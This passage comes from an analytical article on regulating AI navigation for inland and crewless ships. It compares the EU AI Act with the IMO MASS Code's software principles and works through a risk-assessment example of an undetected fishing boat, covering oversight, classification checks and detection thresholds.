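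So navigation AI on an inland vessel is probably not high-risk under the Act's current text. Orzechowski's argument is stronger as a claim about what the law should be, because software that can steer a 3,000-tonne vessel into a lock gate is at least as dangerous as much of what the Act covers.

The EU could close the gap by adding the inland vessel directive to Annex I. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III without a new law if they fall within one of its existing areas and are comparably risky. Traffic management on waterways would fit under critical infrastructure, but a barge's navigation system might not, because it operates a vessel rather than the waterway.

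Orzechowski describes two ways to combine the AI Act with inland shipping rules: referring to the Act or copying its relevant provisions. Referring to it is less work for regulators, but companies then have to piece together their duties from several laws. Copying also has an advantage on the Rhine, because Switzerland belongs to the CCNR but not to the EU. Writing AI requirements into ES-TRIN would be better than either option. CESNI's working group on remote operation could start with human oversight and record-keeping, which matter whether or not the software uses AI.

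### What still applies

Under the Act, a company that uses AI on a barge must at least take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Read literally, the Act exempts high-risk marine equipment from this duty, because the literacy article isn't among the few that apply to Section B. A firm could therefore have to train staff to use a barge's low-risk AI but not the high-risk AI in a ship's radar. The safety rules for crews will usually require training anyway.

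Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also covers AI providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A shipowner whose Liberian-flagged vessel navigates itself into Rotterdam arguably meets this test, though the owner would have few duties under the Act.

EU data law may be more useful after an accident. Orzechowski expects the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, to cover autonomous vessels as connected products. The owner could then demand the data the vessel's equipment generates and pass it on, for example to an independent expert. This would help if the owner suspects that a track guidance assistant caused an accident but the manufacturer holds the records.

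Orzechowski also expects authorities to use the Data Act to oversee vessels in real time. That seems optimistic, because the Act lets public bodies demand data from companies only when they have an exceptional need, such as a public emergency. Routine supervision needs a separate legal basis, such as the reporting conditions for the *Progres*.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies when recordings identify people. Pictures of passing boats can do so, and recordings of remote operators almost always will. Companies can record people only for a lawful and clearly defined purpose, and they should delete the data when they no longer need it.

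### The MASS Code's eight software principles

The IMO chapter on software applies to everything from a simple alarm program to a neural network, but doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Administrations should consider its eight principles when they approve a ship, and may use software quality standards to do this. A footnote lists several such standards, none of which deals specifically with AI.

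Proportionality is one of the easier principles to test. Software should have an explicit operational design domain, and nobody should use it beyond what the concept of operations covers. If a camera system's domain requires at least two miles of visibility, testers can simulate thicker fog and check whether the system reports that it has left its domain.

Surveyors can also test controllability, at least in part. The people in charge should be able to understand the software's output, check its behaviour at any time, take over and give it directions. A surveyor can watch an operator do each of these things and time the takeover. But the Code only requires a time frame that "minimizes risk and disruption", so someone still has to set the maximum takeover time.

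Reliability and robustness are harder to judge. Reliability means that the software stays effective throughout its life, and robustness means that it performs consistently "in a variety of circumstances". Testers could run a navigation system through 10,000 simulated encounters, but the Code doesn't specify how many encounters are enough, which ones to include or how many failures are acceptable.

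The principle of safety and security calls for identifying and reducing the risks of both accidental harm and attacks for as long as the software is in use. Specialists can try to break into a system, but a failed attempt proves only that they couldn't get in with the time and tools they had.

The Code deals with unintended bias in a single sentence. In other fields, bias in AI usually means unfair treatment of people. On a ship, it could mean that a camera system trained mainly on Norwegian leisure boats often misses wooden canoes off West Africa. Testers can measure this by comparing detection rates for different kinds of boat. The Code doesn't specify which kinds to compare or how large a difference is acceptable.

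Transparency and accountability are mainly a matter of documents and organisation. An auditor can check whether the developer has recorded its methods, data sources and design procedures, and whether the company has arrangements for oversight, impact assessment and audits. These checks are worth doing, but a supplier with perfect records could still have built a system that fails to detect canoes.

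### Human oversight in the two texts

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses many of the same issues as the Code's controllability clause. The two differ most on over-reliance and on stopping the system.

| What the person should be able to do | AI Act, Article 14 | MASS Code, controllability clause |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Know its abilities and limits, and interpret its output correctly | Get accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information |
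| Check it | Monitor it and detect anomalies | Verify its output and performance at any time |
| Avoid over-reliance | Stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much | Not mentioned |
| Overrule it | Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Take over, adjust or override it in time to minimise risk |
| Direct it | Not mentioned | Give it timely input and get feedback |
| Stop it | Use a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | Not mentioned, but other chapters cover fallback states |

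The Code's clause should mention over-reliance, because the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the means to check their position but didn't. However, a stop button suits a factory robot better than a ship, which keeps moving after its software stops. The Code's fallback states are a better way to handle a ship that is still moving.

Neither text sets a number. Under the AI Act, oversight should match the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use, and the maker is the first to judge what that means.

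### One missed boat, from function to acceptance

Risk assessment turns the Code's general principles into requirements for a particular ship. IMO lists several suitable methods, including RBAT, a risk-based assessment tool for autonomous ships. DNV developed RBAT for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which supports the EU and its member states on ship safety.

Suppose a crewless cargo ship 100 metres long crosses a bay at 12 knots at dusk while an operator ashore supervises it. An open fishing boat with two people in it is ahead. The boat has no transponder and gives only a weak radar echo.

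An RBAT team starts with what the ship has to do. It divides navigation into smaller functions, such as detecting other vessels, and notes who or what performs each one and who supervises it. Here the software detects vessels and the remote operator supervises.

The team then considers how the function could fail. The software might report the fishing boat too late, in the wrong place or not at all. It could miss the boat because the sun is low, because a filter removes weak radar echoes along with those from waves, or because the training pictures included too few open boats. The worst realistic outcome is that the ship runs the boat down and both people die.

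Under the Code, designers should eliminate a hazard if they can, so the team should first ask whether the ship could avoid the fishing ground. If it can't, the team lists the safeguards that could still prevent a collision after the software fails to detect the boat.

When the software misses a boat in low sun, the ship may have only one weak safeguard left, even if it has radar, an operator and a fallback state. The fallback state starts only when the ship detects a problem, which it won't do if the software has missed the boat. The operator is looking at pictures from the same cameras, with the same low sun in them. If a single program combines the radar and camera data, one mistake in it could discard the evidence from both.

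To decide whether the risk is acceptable, RBAT compares the severity of the worst outcome with the effectiveness of the remaining safeguards. This avoids estimating how often new software fails, which nobody knows. One weak safeguard shouldn't be enough when two people could die, so the applicant has to change the design or the operation. The applicant could add a thermal camera with its own software and an alarm that goes straight to the operator, and make the ship slow down at dusk.

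How far it has to slow down depends on the camera's range. Assume that the alarm takes 10 seconds, the operator needs 60 seconds to respond, and the ship then needs 400 metres to turn clear:

At 12 knots: 70 s × 6.2 m/s + 400 m ≈ 830 m

At 6 knots: 70 s × 3.1 m/s + 400 m ≈ 620 m

If the thermal camera reliably detects an open boat at 700 metres, the ship can cross at 6 knots but not at 12. The team can add this speed limit to the operational envelope and the detection range to the test plan. It should then repeat the assessment, because a slower ship spends more time in the bay and may be harder to steer.

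### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Code also refers to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A team draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. For each command, the team considers four kinds of mistake: not giving it when the ship needs it, giving it when it is dangerous, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too early or too late. The team then works out what could cause each mistake.

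This can reveal accidents that a list of broken parts would not include, because every component works. For example, the software detects both the fishing boat and a ferry and correctly turns the ship to avoid the ferry, but the turn takes it towards the fishing boat. The operator sees this and takes over, but the video is three seconds old, so the operator steers based on where the boat was.

Under the Code, risk assessments should cover such "systemic" hazards, which include unforeseen interactions between parts of a system. STPA is well suited to finding them, but it doesn't determine which risks are acceptable. A team could use STPA to find the dangerous situations and RBAT to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

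### What classification societies check

Classification societies then need something their surveyors can inspect. IACS requirement UR E22, one of the standards in the Code's footnote, sorts a ship's computer systems into three categories by how dangerous a failure would be. Steering control is normally in the highest category, where suppliers must meet the strictest requirements for documents, tests and control of software changes. But the standard excludes the navigation equipment that SOLAS requires, and its general software checks can't establish whether a neural network has learned to recognise a canoe.

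In 2023, DNV published separate guidance on AI for use in any industry. A developer following it makes specific claims about a system and supports each with evidence. For the thermal camera, the claim could be that it detects open boats at least four metres long from 700 metres away at dusk. The evidence might include test results for different kinds of boat and sea conditions, a record of the training data, and a plan for repeating the tests after an update.

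A claim this specific is much more useful than a statement that the system is "robust". A surveyor can see that the claim doesn't cover a three-metre kayak, and the administration can then restrict the ship's route or ask for more tests.

### Who decides what is good enough?

The main criticism of rules like the Code's is that without thresholds, the companies that make and check the systems end up setting the standard. Orzechowski warns that regulators who set only goals may come to depend on industry experts to interpret them, which another writer she cites calls a "subtle form of regulatory capture". She wasn't writing about the MASS Code, but the concern applies to it, especially where an administration lacks the staff to challenge an applicant. A classification society often checks the result, but the owner or shipyard pays its fees.

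The fishing boat example shows how much discretion this leaves. Suppose a ship meets ten small boats a day, and one in a hundred is on a collision course. If the software misses 1% of boats, it will miss one on a collision course about once in 1,000 days. If the operator independently catches nine out of ten of those, this falls to once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. But a hundred such ships would still have almost four of these misses a year between them. And if the operator usually misses the same boats as the software, a single ship would still have one close to once in 1,000 days.

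The Code requires a comparison between the safety of autonomous and conventional ships, but there is no agreed figure for how often human lookouts miss small boats.

The reply is that fixed thresholds would be premature, because with so few ships in service, regulators could easily choose the wrong number. Orzechowski's warning about locking in poor thresholds applies here too. She would also vary the requirements with the risk, so that a vessel on a quiet waterway faces lighter rules than one in heavy traffic, which a single worldwide detection rate wouldn't allow.

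Very strict thresholds are also almost impossible to verify. IEC 61508, a general safety standard to which the Code refers, has four safety levels for electronic systems in continuous use. The second-lowest requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Under the statistical rule used for Seafar's accident record, one ship would have to run for about 340 years without such a failure to show that it meets this level. For software, the standard therefore relies largely on rules about how developers should work.

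The reply is convincing for overall accident rates, but not for requirements that can be checked with a yes-or-no test, such as that the override works when the navigation software has frozen, or that a camera system reports when fog has taken it outside the conditions it was designed for. Administrations could make these requirements mandatory now.

Administrations should agree on detection tests before setting pass marks. Every applicant could run the same scenarios, including an open boat at dusk, a kayak in waves and a person in the water, and report both misses and successes. After several years, IMO would have comparable results it could use to set a minimum pass mark. The administrations should keep some scenarios secret, because a supplier that knows the whole test can train its software to pass it.
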